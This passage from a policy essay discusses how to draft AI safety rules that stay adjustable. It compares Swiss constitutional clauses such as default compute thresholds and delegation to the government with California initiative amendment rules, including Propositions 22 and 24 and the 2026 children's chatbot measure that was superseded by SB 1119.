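Swiss courts could enforce such a limit better if the article gave the power to the government rather than parliament, because courts can usually refuse to apply an unconstitutional government ordinance but not an unconstitutional act of parliament.

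Another option is to let parliament make exceptions, as the federal debt rule does. The rule caps federal spending, but parliament can raise the cap in exceptional circumstances by a majority of all members of each chamber, which is 101 of 200 in the National Council and 24 of 46 in the Council of States. Being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against. An AI article could let parliament suspend a test by the same majority. Parliament could then respond to a treaty or an emergency, but each member would have to take a public position.

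A **default clause** says what applies until someone acts. It gives drafters their best chance of using a number safely, because the number can be temporary. Campaigners could combine the three kinds of clause like this:

> 1. To protect the public, anyone releasing an AI model that could contribute substantially to mass casualties must first have it assessed independently.
> 2. The Federal Council designates the assessors and decides by ordinance which models need an assessment. It reviews the criteria every year.
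> 3. Until this ordinance is in force, every model trained with more than 10^25 operations needs an assessment.
> 4. This article expires ten years after its adoption.

If the government does nothing, the fixed number applies and no one can legally release a new large model in Switzerland, because there are no approved assessors. Swiss companies and chatbot users would soon demand an ordinance. The fallback for second homes similarly hurt the people who wanted milder rules. But a foreign developer might skip such a small market, and residents would then lose access to its new models because of a dispute between campaigners and the government.

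A hostile government could also write criteria so narrow that no model needs an assessment. A court might find that this defeats the article, but somebody would have to bring a case. A company that has to pay for an assessment has an obvious reason to sue, but a resident worried about an unassessed model would probably struggle to show that it affects her more than anyone else. In the disputes over second homes, environmental organisations could appeal on the public's behalf, and an AI article would need to give some organisation a similar right.

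### Statutes that a legislature cannot freely amend

Moving an AI rule from a constitution to a statute doesn't always make it easier to change. California has let citizens propose and pass laws since 1911. According to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025), they had submitted 2,152 initiatives, including constitutional amendments, by December 2025. Of these, 19% collected enough signatures, and voters approved 35% of the 401 on the ballot.

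In an ordinary legislature, a later majority can rewrite any statute. But California's constitution lets legislators change a statute passed by initiative only with voters' approval, unless the initiative itself allows otherwise. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the campaign behind one such measure, points out that this gives voters complete control over later amendments. This is close to the Swiss procedure for constitutional amendments proposed by parliament, except that the Swiss procedure also requires a majority of cantons.

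Gigafact, a fact-checking network, reports that 11 of the 21 American states with statute initiatives put no limits on when or how legislators may amend or repeal the resulting laws. California is one of only two states that require a new popular vote for such changes, unless the initiative itself waives that requirement.

Most California initiatives do contain a waiver, but with conditions. According to Micheli's *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures*, the Legislature usually needs more than a simple majority, most often two thirds, and its change must be consistent with the measure or further its purposes. Two measures that voters approved in November 2020 show how much these conditions can differ.

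Proposition 22 let companies such as Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. The companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, according to CalMatters (2026). Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 7465*, legislators can amend the measure only if seven eighths of each chamber agree, and only in ways that further its purpose. Changing the rule on drivers' status never counts as furthering that purpose. Legislators must also publish the final text of an amending bill at least 12 business days before either chamber passes it.

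Six of the 40 state senators can therefore block any amendment. According to the labour law blog OnLabor, even the Democrats' large majorities could not reach the required seven eighths. The drafters also declared that certain separate laws, such as those on who may bargain for drivers, counted as amendments. An appeal court struck out that part in *Castellanos v. State of California*, and the state supreme court upheld the rule on drivers' status in 2024.

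Proposition 24 strengthened consumers' control over their personal data. Its amendment clause, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 25. Amendment*, requires only a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature. But amendments must further the measure's purpose of protecting consumers' rights, including privacy. Legislators can easily make the law stricter, but anyone who thinks an amendment weakens it can challenge the change in court. SCOCAblog, which covers the state supreme court, explains that judges interpret such limits on the legislature strictly.

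Legislators have used this freedom to keep up with technology. In 2024, without needing voters' approval, they gave special protection to data from people's brains and nerves and clarified that the law covers personal information that an AI system can reproduce.

The one-way clause suits privacy better than AI testing, because a compute threshold may need to move up or down. Legislators could defend raising the threshold only if the rule's stated purpose included exempting harmless models, but companies could then argue in court that a stricter rule violates that purpose.

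### The AI measure that voters never saw

In late 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and OpenAI filed rival California initiatives on children's use of chatbots. OpenAI's initiative largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have barred minors from some chatbots. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) identifies it as a proposed statute, although some news reports called it a constitutional amendment.

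The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. It delegated the audit rules to the attorney general. It also accepted age checks that met a substantially similar state or federal law, so companies would not have needed a second system if other rules changed. Delegating rules and accepting compliance with similar laws are both good ways to keep technical detail out of a text that is hard to amend.

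But the measure itself contained the core definitions. It limited "severe harm" to significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Changing that definition would have required a two-thirds vote in each chamber and the governor's signature, and the change would have had to be consistent with the measure's purposes. Those purposes included encouraging innovation, which could have helped a company challenge a stricter amendment.

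| | Proposition 22 | Proposition 24 | AI measure of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in the Assembly (80 members) | 70 | 41 | 54 |
| Votes needed in the Senate (40 members) | 35 | 21 | 27 |
| Amendments must further the purpose | Yes, and may not change drivers' status | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Approved in 2020 | Approved in 2020 | Never reached the ballot |

Critics objected to the definitions and to how hard they would be to correct. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told the broadcaster KQED, "We can’t just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appear, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He suspected this was why OpenAI was interested in a ballot measure. CalMatters reported that state senator Steve Padilla also complained about how hard the measure would be to revise.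 In March 2026 a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure.

The sponsors had also left open the option of going through the legislature instead. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said he would have preferred quick legislation to a ballot campaign, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). California law lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election if legislators offer an acceptable compromise, much as Swiss committees can withdraw theirs after an indirect counter-proposal.

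In 2026, legislators passed SB 1119, an ordinary statute, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law imposes time limits on minors' chatbot use and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The ballot measure would only have given parents tools to set time limits themselves. OpenAI supported the bill, and O’Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, said the bill built partly on the company's work on the initiative.

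It is unclear how much the initiative contributed. Legislators were already interested in the subject before the ballot campaign, having passed a bill on children and chatbots in 2025, which Newsom vetoed. The threat of a vote may still have made the governor and the companies more willing to accept a law. If SB 1119 covers the wrong products, a simple majority can amend it in the next session, and companies that find it too strict can lobby for amendments.
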